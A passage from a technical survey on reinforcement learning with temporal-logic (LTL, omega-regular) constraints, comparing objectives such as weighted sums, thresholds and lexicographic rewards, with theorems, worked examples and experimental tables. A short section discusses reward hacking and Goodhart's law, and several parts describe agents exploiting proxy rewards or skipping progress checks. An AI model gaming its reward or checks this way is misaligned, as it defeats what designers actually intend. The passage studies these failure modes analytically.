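These results support LCP as a way to satisfy formulas, with some reservations. LCP could sample any state directly, whereas the baselines learned from runs of limited length. In Pacman, success meant having collected the food and avoided the ghost for 100 steps rather than forever. More importantly, every action in the environment cost 1, so every policy had about the same average cost. The experiments therefore barely tested whether LCP handles a real conflict between the formula and the task reward, and the evidence that it does comes from the theorem.

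In a further experiment with the robot that walks between an office and a coffee room, the costs didn't reward progress. Standing still cost as much as walking, so under the planned policy the robot stood still almost all the time and occasionally took a random step. This policy satisfied the formula with probability 1, but a single round trip could take exponentially long. When the researchers added deadlines to the formula, the robot completed each round in 10 steps. They also suggest lowering the cost of frequent accepting visits. This would not remove LCP's guarantee, because LCP enforces the formula separately from the costs.

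### Certain satisfaction and a discounted reward

With costs of 4 and 7, no memoryless policy that satisfies the formula averages exactly 4, so LCP aims only for a cost within a tolerance of the best. In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) aim to maximise the discounted task reward among policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. They show that with discounting, even policies with unlimited memory may not reach the best value.

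A small example shows why the maximum may not exist. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 per step, or leave for a goal where it receives nothing more. The formula is "eventually reach the goal". Suppose the agent leaves with probability q at each step, and let V be its expected discounted reward. With probability 1 − q it stays, receives 1 and faces the same choice again, so V = (1 − q)(1 + γV), which gives

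V = (1 − q) / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

The table shows the results for γ = 0.9.

| Probability q of leaving at each step | Average number of steps before leaving | Task reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0 | never leaves | 10 | 0 |

Lowering q increases the task reward and keeps the satisfaction probability at 1, until q reaches 0 and the formula fails. Memory doesn't change this, because an agent that satisfies the formula must leave at some point, and it would have earned more by leaving one step later. The task reward can therefore approach 10 but never reach it while satisfying the formula.

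Zeitler and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Miller and colleagues that an optimal policy exists if the formula is a pure safety requirement ("never leave the safe states") and some policy satisfies it with certainty. The problem comes from requirements that the agent can always postpone.

When no policy is optimal, a designer can still ask for one within some ε of the best possible reward. Zeitler and colleagues construct it as follows:

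1. Remove every state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula with probability 1, along with every action that might lead to such a state.
2. In what remains, compute a policy that maximises the task reward and ignores the formula.
3. Compute another policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 from any remaining state.
4. Follow the reward-maximising policy for k steps, then switch permanently to the one that satisfies the formula.

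If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, switching after k steps loses at most r_max · γᵏ / (1 − γ). (The inequality in the condition for choosing k is reversed in the paper's proof.) In the example above, k = 44 keeps the loss below 0.1. The agent stays for 44 steps, earns 9.9 and then leaves.

A memoryless policy can match this reward by choosing actions at random. In each state, its probability of taking an action is the proportion of the time that the original policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. The memoryless version of the 44-step policy leaves with a probability of about 0.00098 per step, so the agent stays for about 1,000 steps on average instead of 44.

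In FlatWorld, with γ = 0.98 and at most one purple visit per step, keeping the loss below 0.5 requires k = 228. The agent may then collect purple regions for 228 steps without visiting red, green or yellow, as long as it avoids blue. A training run lasts only 120 steps, so throughout the run this near-optimal agent would look just like one that ignores everything in the formula except the need to avoid blue. The goal that Shah and colleagues set for FlatWorld also combines a discounted task reward with strict priority for the formula, so it may have no optimal policy either.

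It may also be impossible to satisfy the formula with probability 1. If wind always carries some risk of blowing the agent into blue, Zeitler and colleagues' algorithm returns "no policy", whereas LCP would look for the policy with the lowest risk. However, Zeitler and colleagues object that LCP may miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, because it only has to come within η of the best.

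### Turning certain satisfaction into a penalty

The four-step construction requires a known environment. For unknown environments, Zeitler and colleagues convert the problem into ordinary reward maximisation. They add a step counter to the environment. After a certain number of steps, each accepting visit has a small chance of marking the run as successful, and a run still unmarked at a later deadline receives a penalty. With the right settings, a policy that maximises the modified reward within a suitable class of policies is near-optimal for the original problem. But the right settings depend on how unlikely the environment's rarest paths are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

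Their experiments use a simpler rule. A run that violates safety or misses the requirement by the final step T receives a penalty of

r_max / ((1 − γ)γᵀ).

A penalty at step T, discounted back to the start, is worth r_max / (1 − γ), the most task reward that any run could collect. A run that fails therefore cannot have a positive return. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.98 and T = 120, for example, the penalty is about 565, which is worth 50 at the start. But a policy that fails in 2% of runs loses only about 1 on average, so the agent would again trade the certainty of satisfying the formula for a larger gain in task reward.

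The main tests were simulated flights in which one or two aircraft followed a leader. At each step, the agent chose between a safe controller and an experimental one, and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the experimental one. Each aircraft also had to reach a target region without coming too close to anything, which always using the experimental controller would have prevented. The table gives the share of the maximum task reward, then the share of successful runs.

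| Training method | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, safety penalty only | 78% / 2% | 94% / 20% | 99% / 0% |
| PPO, full penalty | 53% / 100% | 89% / 100% | 59% / 100% |
| SAC, full penalty | 49% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| CPO, separate constraint | 41% / 100% | 24% / 0% | 23% / 12% |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are standard deep learning algorithms for maximising a reward. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) measures violations separately from the reward and tries to keep them under a limit. Only PPO with the full penalty succeeded in all three scenarios, and satisfying the requirement reduced its task reward by 5 to 40 percentage points. With two aircraft, SAC collected the whole task reward but never sent either aircraft to the target.

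These figures favour the method somewhat. For every method except the PPO baseline, the researchers picked the policy with the highest success rate at any point in training, and CPO trained for only about a quarter as long as the others. An observed success rate of 100% also doesn't establish that the satisfaction probability is 1. If the researchers used 100 starting conditions, as they did for their training curves, a true failure rate of almost 3% would still be compatible with seeing no failures.

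In another test, a satellite had to move to a new orbit with as little thrust as possible. The best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum without an obstacle but, surprisingly, only 37% more with one. Zeitler and colleagues attribute the difference to the large variation between training runs. They also suggest that the penalty for missing the orbit was so much larger than the penalty for using thrust that training hardly responded to energy use.

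### A threshold on one property

*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) offers a method for designers who can accept a known level of risk. It maximises the probability of one property while keeping the probability of another above a threshold. Both properties are omega-regular, so the objective has no numerical task reward. The method addresses a conflict between parts of the formula, typically safety and progress.

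In their example, an agent must reach a target and avoid an unsafe state. Action a is always safe and reaches the target in 50% of runs. Action b enters the unsafe state in 40% of runs but is still the best choice for the single formula G(¬u) & F t, where u means unsafe and t means target, so b must satisfy the formula in 50% to 60% of runs. The table assumes 60%.

| Policy | Reaches the target safely | Enters the unsafe state |
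|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 0% |
| Always b | 60% | 40% |
| b with probability 1/4, otherwise a | 52.5% | 10% |

Under the single formula, a run that enters the unsafe state and a run that safely misses the target are equal failures. Maximising the formula's probability therefore adds 10 successes per 100 runs but also 40 unsafe entries. Wagner and colleagues instead maximise the probability of reaching the target and require at least 90% of runs to be safe. The best policy then chooses b with probability 1/4, because 1/4 × 40% is exactly the permitted 10%.

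The best policy may need randomness here because always choosing a leaves some of the permitted risk unused, and always choosing b exceeds it. Memory can be necessary too. A designer might want the agent that can stay or leave for good to stay forever as often as possible, but require it to leave in at least 90% of runs. A memoryless agent with a fixed probability above 0 of leaving at each step will eventually leave in every run, and one with a probability of 0 never will. To stay forever in 10% of runs, the agent has to make one random choice at the start and remember it. Wagner and colleagues use a similar example with two actions.

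They prove that an optimal policy always exists when some policy meets the threshold, unlike in Zeitler and colleagues' discounted problem. Choosing randomly between two memoryless policies, once at the start, is enough to achieve the optimum. If the threshold is 100%, a single memoryless policy is enough.

The threshold applies to the average over all runs. In the example, three quarters of the runs carry no risk and a quarter carry a risk of 40%, so the average risk is 10%. That average may be what matters for a fleet of delivery robots, but a patient treated by a policy with a 40% risk still faces that higher risk.

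If the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the optimal policy. The program's variables are the probabilities of settling in each end component and of taking each action that might lead out of one. Its equations make the probability of entering a component equal the probability of settling there or leaving.

In one example, a risky first action leads with probability 0.75 to a component where the agent can satisfy both the constraint and the objective, and with probability 0.25 to one where it can satisfy neither. A cautious first action leads to a component where the agent can satisfy only the constraint. If the constraint must hold with probability at least 0.9, the agent can take the risky action with probability at most 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Its probability of achieving the objective is then at most 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

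In an unknown environment, Wagner and colleagues' algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and solves the linear program again as data accumulate. Both the violation of the threshold and the shortfall in the objective go to zero in the limit, but the algorithm has no finite-time guarantee. The work is theoretical, with no experiments.

It also shows that translating the two properties separately into average rewards, using Le and colleagues' method, can fail even though each translation works alone. For instance, if the agent must keep visiting two places, the two rewards may require it to commit to incompatible patterns of behaviour. An agent that alternates between the places satisfies both properties but may still receive an average reward of 0 for one of them. Wagner and colleagues fix this with a pair of rewards that share memory, so that the agent commits to one component for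 both properties.

Thresholds on numerical penalties are more common in reinforcement learning than thresholds on formulas. A constrained MDP limits the expected total penalty. Zeitler and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a limit that guarantees the agent never enters an unsafe state.

### Average reward ranked below the formula

For a task that never ends, the long-run average reward may be a more natural measure than a discounted sum, which mostly reflects the first few hundred steps. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, maximise the average task reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. They call this a lexicographic objective, because it compares policies by the formula first and uses the reward only to break ties.

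Their example has two states. The agent must visit state *a* infinitely often but receives a reward of 1 per step for staying in the other state. If it stays for *k* steps between visits, its average reward is *k*/(*k* + 2), because each round trip takes two steps without reward. With *k* = 198, the average is 0.99. No fixed *k* gives an average of 1, but an agent that keeps increasing *k* achieves it and still visits *a* infinitely often. So an optimal policy exists, although it needs infinite memory. Under discounting, even this agent would fall short of the maximum, because its early trips would reduce its return by a fixed amount.

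A long-run average reward does not reflect anything temporary, such as penalties incurred on a journey. In the example where the agent stays for a reward or leaves for the goal, every agent that leaves has an average of 0, whether it leaves after ten steps or a million. Voloshin and colleagues include the separate term J to account for temporary effects.

To learn such policies without a model, Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine with one extra bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the ordinary task reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, every step gives a reward lower than any ordinary one. The bit returns to 0 when the agent makes an accepting transition. The agent can therefore spend most of its time on the task, but it must occasionally show that it can still make progress on the formula. If β is 0.001 and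 the bit stays at 1 for 50 steps each time, it is 1 about 5% of the time. A smaller β brings the average reward closer to the optimum and makes accepting transitions rarer.

The method learns in one continuous run without resets, so the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the formula must be one that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. "Visit yellow infinitely often" meets the second condition but "never enter blue" doesn't, so the method can't be used for the full FlatWorld formula. If the designer knew which actions might lead into blue, they could remove those actions in advance and use the method for the recurring visits, provided the agent could still move between all remaining states.

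Designers can rank several formulas in the same way. Hahn and colleagues studied ranked omega-regular objectives in 2023. Wagner and colleagues note that ranking can express only constraints that must hold with probability 1. In their example, ranking safety first leads to action a and ranking the target first leads to action b, so neither order produces the policy that chooses b 25% of the time.

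### The weighted sum

Most of these methods rely on finding end components or on keeping separate estimates for a finite number of states. Neither is practical in a continuous environment where the policy is a neural network. Deep reinforcement learning therefore usually combines the two objectives into a single reward:

total reward = task reward + λ × LTL proxy reward.

The designer chooses the weight λ, and any standard algorithm can then maximise the total. Zeitler and colleagues say that the usual practice is to combine reward components with adjustable coefficients, and that finding good coefficients takes a lot of computation.

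| Objective | When it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost among probability-optimal policies | A small, finite environment with a simulator, where some risk of failure may be unavoidable | Needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities; without suitable costs or deadlines, progress can be extremely slow |
| Highest discounted reward with satisfaction probability 1 | Some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, and early rewards matter most | There may be no optimal policy, and the agent gains by postponing what the formula requires |
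| Threshold on one property while maximising another | Safety and progress conflict, and the designer knows how much risk is acceptable | Has no numerical task reward; the threshold holds on average, so some runs may be much riskier |
| Average reward ranked below the formula | A task that continues forever without resets and requires recurring visits | Excludes "never" clauses and ignores temporary costs |
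| Weighted sum | A large or continuous environment with a neural-network policy | The designer has to find a suitable weight |

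## When optimising the formula's proxy ignores the task reward

The weighted sum replaces a strict ranking of two objectives with a single number. *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper on cycle experience replay, proves that a large enough weight λ restores the strict ranking. The proof requires a gap in proxy value between the best policies and the rest. Without that gap, raising λ can improve the proxy by ever smaller amounts while the task reward falls towards its minimum.

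### The weighted objective and its guarantee

To make their original goal trainable, Shah and colleagues replace the satisfaction probability with the eventually discounted proxy value V(π). The new goal is to maximise the task reward R(π) among policies with V(π) = V_max, where V_max is the highest proxy value.

A common way to remove such a constraint is to charge for violating it, here by subtracting λ(V_max − V(π)) from the task reward. V_max is the same for every policy, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. What remains is the weighted objective:

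maximise R(π) + λV(π).

The value gap ε is the difference between V_max and the best proxy value among policies that fall short of V_max. (If those policies have no best value, ε uses the limit they approach.) Suppose that ε is above zero and that every single-step task reward lies between R_min and R_max. The theorem states that if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

then any policy that maximises the weighted objective reaches V_max and has the highest task reward among the policies that do.

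The proof compares a policy π̃ that reaches V_max with a policy π that doesn't:

1. The discounted task reward of any policy lies between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
2. By the definition of the gap, V(π̃) is at least V(π) + ε. The weighted score of π̃ is therefore at least R_min/(1 − γ) + λV(π) + λε.
3. The condition on λ makes λε larger than (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ). The score of π̃ is therefore above R_max/(1 − γ) + λV(π).
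4. By step 1, that is at least R(π) + λV(π), the score of π.

So π̃ scores higher than π even if π̃ has the worst possible task reward and π has the best. Any optimal policy must therefore reach V_max. All policies that reach V_max have the same proxy term, so the task reward alone determines which of them is optimal.

The theorem describes an optimum but doesn't guarantee that one exists. In the earlier example, where an agent earns more task reward the later it leaves for the goal, every policy that eventually leaves reaches V_max, and the policy that never leaves falls far short of it. But none of the policies that eventually leave has the highest task reward.

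### How large the weight has to be

If task rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100/ε, so a gap of ε = 0.01 requires a weight above 10,000, and a gap of 0.0001 requires one above 1,000,000.

If failing runs never reach an accepting state, V(π) is the satisfaction probability divided by 1 − γ. A difference of δ in satisfaction probability then gives a value gap of δ/(1 − γ), and the bound simplifies to (R_max − R_min)/δ. A weight of 10,000 is therefore enough if every policy outside the best group has a satisfaction probability at least 0.01 percentage points lower.

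Shah and colleagues used a weight of 100 for FlatWorld in the earlier version of their experiments. By the same calculation, the theorem covers that weight only if the difference is at least one percentage point. The weight needed for the guarantee can also be too large to use. Palasamudram and colleagues' worst-case gap for an environment with ten states was about 10⁻¹¹⁰, which would require a weight of about 10¹¹⁰.

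Very large weights also make training harder. If a purple region is worth 1 and an accepting visit is worth 10,000, a 0.1% error in the estimated value of one accepting visit equals the reward from ten purple regions. Exact optimisation would still break ties by task reward, but a neural network trained on noisy estimates might not learn to.

### When there is no gap

If there are only finitely many policies, a gap always exists, because one can list their proxy values and subtract the second-highest from the highest. (If all the values are equal, every policy is proxy-optimal and the weight doesn't matter.)

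A gap can also exist when there are infinitely many policies. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and that number becomes the next state. The formula requires the agent to reach 1 infinitely often. One policy always picks 1. All the others draw numbers from very narrow bell curves centred between 0 and 0.0001, so they never pick exactly 1. The first policy has the maximum proxy value, and the others have a value of 0. Shah and colleagues call the example toyish and leave to future work a fuller account of when a gap exists.

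The policies trained in FlatWorld with PPO are Gaussian, so they add random noise to every action. However small the noise, each lap carries some risk of entering blue. As with the earlier policies that fail very late, less noise means a higher proxy value, but the satisfaction probability stays at 0. The noise is never exactly zero, so for any such policy there is another with a slightly higher proxy value, and none reaches the maximum.

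In an appendix, Shah and colleagues discuss the case where no policy attains V_max. In that case, ε is 0 and no finite weight satisfies the theorem's condition. They write that as λ grows, optimisation will continually try to improve the proxy and ignore the resulting changes in the task reward.

The gap can be zero even when a best policy exists, if other policies come arbitrarily close to it. The theorem fails in this case too, and the appendix doesn't cover it.

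### The weight as an exchange rate

At any fixed weight λ, the task reward still affects which policy scores higher. Switching from one policy to another raises the weighted score exactly when the loss in task reward is less than λ times the gain in proxy value, so one unit of proxy value offsets a loss of λ units of task reward.

With λ = 100 and γ = 0.98, one extra percentage point of satisfaction probability raises the proxy value by 0.5 and the weighted score by 50. Visiting a purple region at every step forever would also add 50 to the score. A policy that improves satisfaction probability by slightly more than one percentage point can therefore score higher even if it gives up all the reward from purple regions in FlatWorld.

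A constructed example shows what happens as the weight grows. A robot chooses a speed v above 0 and at most 1. It satisfies the formula with probability 1 − v and earns a task reward of 10√v. To keep the numbers simple, let the proxy value equal the satisfaction probability. The weighted score is

10√v + λ(1 − v).

Its slope is 5/√v − λ, which is zero at v = 25/λ² (for weights of at least 5).

| Weight λ | Best speed | Satisfaction probability | Task reward |
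|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.1 |

Raising the weight from 50 to 500 increases the satisfaction probability by 0.0099 and cuts the task reward by 90%. At a weight of 500, the higher probability adds 4.95 to the objective, while the lost task reward subtracts only 0.9. As the weight increases further, the task reward approaches 0.

Suppose the robot may also stand still, which satisfies the formula with certainty but earns no task reward. If the formula had strict priority, the optimum would be v = 0. The optimum under the weighted objective is still v = 25/λ², which is above 0 for every λ, so the two optima are never equal.

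With a gap, the theorem would apply again, but the task reward would not improve. If standing still is not allowed and the speed has to be a multiple of 0.000001, the slowest speed is the only proxy-optimal policy. The robot chooses it once λ exceeds about 4,142, and its task reward is then 0.01. At such weights, the task reward only breaks ties between proxy-optimal policies, and here there is only one. The theorem's worst-case reasoning would give a weight of about 10 million, far more than is needed here.

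The result also depends on how the task reward grows with speed. If the robot earns 10v instead of 10√v, the weighted score is λ + (10 − λ)v. For weights below 10, the best speed is 1, which gives the full task reward and certain failure. For weights above 10, slower is always better. At exactly 10, all speeds score the same. No weight makes a compromise such as v = 0.05 the only best speed, although a designer might well prefer it.

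### How the task reward changes as the weight grows

Shah and colleagues note that, without a gap, successive policies could in theory have arbitrarily different task rewards. For exact optima, this can be narrowed down. Suppose policy 1 is optimal at weight λ₁ and policy 2 is optimal at a larger weight λ₂. Since neither can beat the other at the weight where the other is optimal,

λ₁(V₂ − V₁) ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ λ₂(V₂ − V₁).

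Because λ₂ is larger than λ₁, both inequalities can hold only if V₂ − V₁ is at least zero. If the weights are non-negative, R₁ − R₂ is then also at least zero. Raising the weight can therefore lower the task reward of the optimum but can't raise it. In the speed example, the loss of 0.9 lies between 50 × 0.0099 = 0.495 and 500 × 0.0099 = 4.95, as the inequalities require.

Training only finds approximate optima, whose task rewards can vary much more. At λ = 500, speeds of 0.0001 and 0.01 have weighted scores of 500.05 and 496. These scores differ by less than 1%, but the faster robot earns ten times as much task reward. Two training runs with similar weighted scores could therefore earn very different task rewards.

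### When a higher proxy value is not an improvement

In the speed example, losing 90% of the task reward is not a mistake if the designer wants strict priority for the formula. A designer who is content with a satisfaction probability of 0.99 should specify it using a threshold like the one Wagner and colleagues use. The best permitted speed is then 0.01, and the task reward is 1.

Other losses of task reward are harder to justify, because the proxy can rise without the policy becoming more likely to satisfy the formula. One cause is that training runs are finite, so an agent that completes laps faster visits accepting states more times before the run ends. This raises the proxy even though eventual discounting does not discount for time.

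Suppose one agent detours to purple regions and needs 55 steps per lap, while another skips them and needs 39. Both satisfy the formula, but in a 120-step FlatWorld run the first reaches the accepting state twice and the second three times. With λ = 100 and γ = 0.98, the third visit adds about 96 to the weighted score. Even visiting a purple region at every step would add only about 46 over the whole run. The faster agent therefore scores higher, although the task reward was supposed to decide between policies that satisfy the formula equally well.

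Rewards based on robustness scores have a related problem. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such a reward for tasks with a fixed time limit. It defines a quantity U that is at most 0 for any run that violates the specification and at most some maximum U* for any run that satisfies it. The average of U therefore can't exceed U* times the satisfaction probability, which gives the lower bound

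satisfaction probability ≥ average of U / U*.

The bound is loose, and the policy with the highest average need not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. For example, let U be the robot's distance from blue in metres, capped at 1. A robot that stays a metre away in 80% of runs and barely touches blue in the rest averages about 0.8, while a robot that always stays 0.3 metres away never violates the rule but averages only 0.3.

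If a designer adds this score to a task reward with a weight of 100, widening the margin from 0.3 to 1 metre adds 70 to the total reward. Ignoring discounting, the robot would give up as many as 69 purple regions for a margin that the formula doesn't require.

### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means that an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted, like the robot that parks in front of a red sign. Goodhart's law describes the same problem more generally. A measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people or programs optimise the measure.

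In the speed example, the proxy equals the probability of satisfying the formula, and the task reward accurately measures what the designer cares about. The task reward is part of the objective, but the proxy outweighs it. The designer can detect the lost task reward by logging the two rewards separately, and can reduce the loss by lowering the proxy's weight. For the robot at the red sign, both logged rewards could be high, and no choice of weight would fix the detector.

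Extra laps and unnecessarily wide margins involve both problems. The proxy no longer tracks whether the formula is satisfied, as in Goodhart's law, and its weight leads the agent to give up task reward to increase it. Lowering the weight reduces this loss, but removing the cause requires a better proxy.

### The FlatWorld test

Shah and colleagues reply that large swings in task reward are rare in practice. They report that their trained policies appear to satisfy the formula and earn a good task reward, and that a designer can adjust λ to trade one against the other. Adjusting λ is sensible, but it gives up the theorem's guarantee, because the designer no longer knows that λ is large enough to give the formula strict priority.

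In one FlatWorld experiment directly relevant to the reply, they trained one agent on both the task reward and the LTL proxy reward, and another on the proxy reward alone. Both agents used CyclER, which adds intermediate rewards for progress through the automaton.

| Training reward | Accepting visits per run | Task reward per run |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 2.0 | 45.3 |
| Proxy only | 2.2 | 27.4 |

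The agent trained on both rewards earned about 65% more task reward than the proxy-only agent and made slightly fewer accepting visits. In sample paths, it changed its route to reach purple regions, including some fairly far from the coloured ones, while the proxy-only agent made no such detours. So at the weight used, optimising the proxy did not make the agent ignore the task reward.

The difference of 0.2 accepting visits is too small to interpret, since Shah and colleagues give the spread as 0.3 visits in the text and 0.5 in their results table. Taken at face value, the averages show that the proxy-only agent gave up 17.9 units of task reward for 0.2 extra visits, or about 90 units per visit. Without discounting, any weight above 90 would therefore rank the proxy-only agent first. If the task reward is spread evenly over the run, discounting it lowers that threshold to about 35.

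With the weight of 100 from the earlier version of the experiments, the agent that neglected purple would have the higher weighted score. If the comparison used a similar weight, the good task reward may be due more to imperfect training than to the objective. The averages are too noisy to confirm this, but the possibility means the result doesn't show that the weighted objective protects the task reward.

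FlatWorld is also an easy test. The only randomness in its moves comes from the agent's own policy, and a detour to purple mainly takes extra time. Even the agent that had no information about purple collected 60% as much task reward as the other agent, because its circuit happened to pass through some of the purple regions. A harder test would put the purple regions next to blue and add wind, so that collecting task reward carried a real risk of violating the formula.

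The earlier version of the paper also includes proxy-only agents in two other environments, trained without CyclER. They averaged at most 0.11 accepting visits per run, so their task rewards aren't evidence of how much task reward an agent loses when it optimises the proxy successfully.

### Other measurements of the task reward

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weight on rule violations during training instead of fixing it in advance. An automaton monitors each rule and issues a penalty when the agent violates it. The program raises the weight on the penalty when the average penalty is above a chosen limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is under the limit.

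The formula therefore has less influence once the agent is within the limit. In the speed example with the reward 10√v and a limit of 1% failures, the weight would settle at about 50 instead of growing indefinitely. With the reward 10v, the weight would hover around 10 while the speed jumped between extremes.

The researchers tested their method, PPO-LTL, in ZonesEnv, where a simulated robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". They compared it with plain PPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which also adjusts its weight but has no automaton to track progress on the rules. They averaged each result over three training runs.

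| Method | Task reward | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | none |
| PPO-LTL, stricter limit | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL, looser limit | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 0.0018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 0.00 |

Following the rules doesn't seem to reduce PPO-LTL's task reward compared with plain PPO, but its reward is 20% to 23% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. Zhang and colleagues call PPO-Lagrangian's high reward deceptive, because the agent ignored the temporal rules and incurred a violation cost of 56.98. They don't give the corresponding cost for PPO-LTL, so a reader can't tell how much compliance it gained in exchange for the lower reward.

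The final weights were so close to zero that the last training updates were probably almost the same as those of plain PPO, which would explain the similar rewards. PPO-Lagrangian also ended with a weight of zero, so its lead over plain PPO may come from something other than the constraint. When PPO-LTL's cost limit was varied from 0.03 to 0.10, the average task reward stayed between 17.86 and 18.61, with no clear trend.

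In CARLA, a driving simulator, PPO-LTL completed more of its routes than plain PPO, averaging 7.7% with the stricter limit and 23.6% with the looser one, compared with 1.3%. A penalty can improve the task reward when it discourages behaviour that also hurts the task, such as crashing. But one variant with a loose limit on collisions and no temporal rules completed 26.9%, with a spread of almost 30 percentage points. Each method had only three runs and completion rates were low throughout, so these results provide little evidence about how much a temporal formula would reduce a competent driver's task performance.

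Zeitler and colleagues' simulated flights, where satisfying the requirement reduced the task reward, remain better evidence of a real conflict.

Kazemi and colleagues give a bound on how much task reward an agent can lose because of the formula, which a fixed weighted sum does not provide. In their two-state example, any agent with finite memory loses some task reward, but the designer can make that loss as small as they like.

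Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine that checks only occasionally for progress on the formula. Extra accepting visits between checks earn no reward, so the agent has no reason to give up task reward to make such visits more often. They prove that sufficiently rare checks keep the average task reward within any chosen tolerance of the best achievable, while the agent still satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability.

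The proof also requires a large enough penalty for resets, which are extra actions that let the agent skip a check or restart the automaton. If the penalty is too small, the agent may collect the task reward, skip each check despite the penalty and never satisfy the formula. The penalty has to be larger when checks are rarer, and the required size again depends on the unknown environment.

The method excludes "never" clauses, so it avoids the trade-off in the speed example. For the formulas and environments it covers, the best achievable satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1. It does not cover a robot whose speed affects its risk of entering blue.

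## When the agent ignores the formula instead

The agent can also learn to pursue the task reward and ignore the formula. Reaching an accepting state may take a long, precise sequence of actions, while the agent can earn task reward from its first steps. It may then become good at collecting the task reward before it receives any proxy reward, and never discover that satisfying the formula would have been worth more.

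### Why training settles on the task reward

Suppose an untrained FlatWorld agent safely reaches red in one run out of ten, continues to green in a tenth of those runs, and then reaches yellow in a tenth of those. It would complete a round in one run out of 1,000. Shah and colleagues trained on batches of 128 runs, so about seven batches out of eight would contain no proxy reward, although most would probably contain visits to purple.

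PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, which makes the problem worse over time. Each update moves the agent closer to purple, and an agent that stays near a cluster of purple regions completes rounds even less often than a random one. Training also gives it no reason to avoid blue, because entering blue only prevents later accepting visits, and it wasn't making any.

Raising the weight λ doesn't help an agent that has never reached an accepting state, because its reward for satisfying the formula stays zero at any weight. Here the objective favours the right behaviour but training doesn't find it, whereas in the previous section the objective itself could favour neglecting the task reward. Shah and colleagues used a weight of 1,000 for their unshaped baseline in FlatWorld. A single accepting visit was therefore worth nearly 1,000, while visiting purple at every step forever would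 be worth 50 after discounting. Even an agent that completed one round in only a tenth of its runs would have outscored any agent that only collected purple.

The SAC agent that ignored its targets in Zeitler and colleagues' two-aircraft flights is a similar case.

### The main comparison

Shah and colleagues tested several proxy rewards, each alongside a separate task reward, in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot environments, ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv. In ZonesEnv, the formula requires a robot to keep visiting four coloured zones, and the task reward is a small penalty for entering hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, the robot must keep pressing two particular buttons and never touch the "gremlins", cubes that move in circles. The task reward there comes from scattered bonus regions.

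All agents used PPO, with five training runs per method. The unshaped baseline, LCER, uses the plain eventually discounted reward with counterfactual experience replay, a way of reusing data. TLTL and BHNR are rewards based on robustness scores. For each method, the researchers chose the weight that produced the most accepting visits. They took the best policies found during training and averaged their results over 50 runs, each longer than the training runs. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

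| Method | FlatWorld visits | FlatWorld task reward | ZonesEnv visits | ZonesEnv task reward | ButtonsEnv visits | ButtonsEnv task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 8.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | −27.8 ± 4.6 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 30.4 ± 5.6 |
| LCER | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 103.4 ± 76.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −3.8 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 118.8 ± 143.2 |
| LCER, no task reward in training | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 30.8 ± 10.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −2.7 ± 0.9 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 13.2 ± 8.5 |
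| TLTL | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −4.0 ± 2.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 9.6 ± 6.7 |
| BHNR | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −0.8 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 35.8 ± 7.9 |

The failure is clearest in FlatWorld. The LCER agent earned more than twice as much task reward as the CyclER agent but never completed a round. In sample paths, it went where purple regions lie close together and visited them repeatedly. When the researchers removed the task reward from training, the same method averaged 0.8 accepting visits, so the task reward was drawing the agent away from the formula. ButtonsEnv shows the same pattern, with 0.6 visits after the removal.

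In ZonesEnv, by contrast, LCER made no accepting visits with or without the task reward, which consisted only of penalties. The agent failed because it never found the proxy reward, not because it pursued another reward. CyclER's agent did learn to visit the zones, but it incurred much higher hazard penalties.

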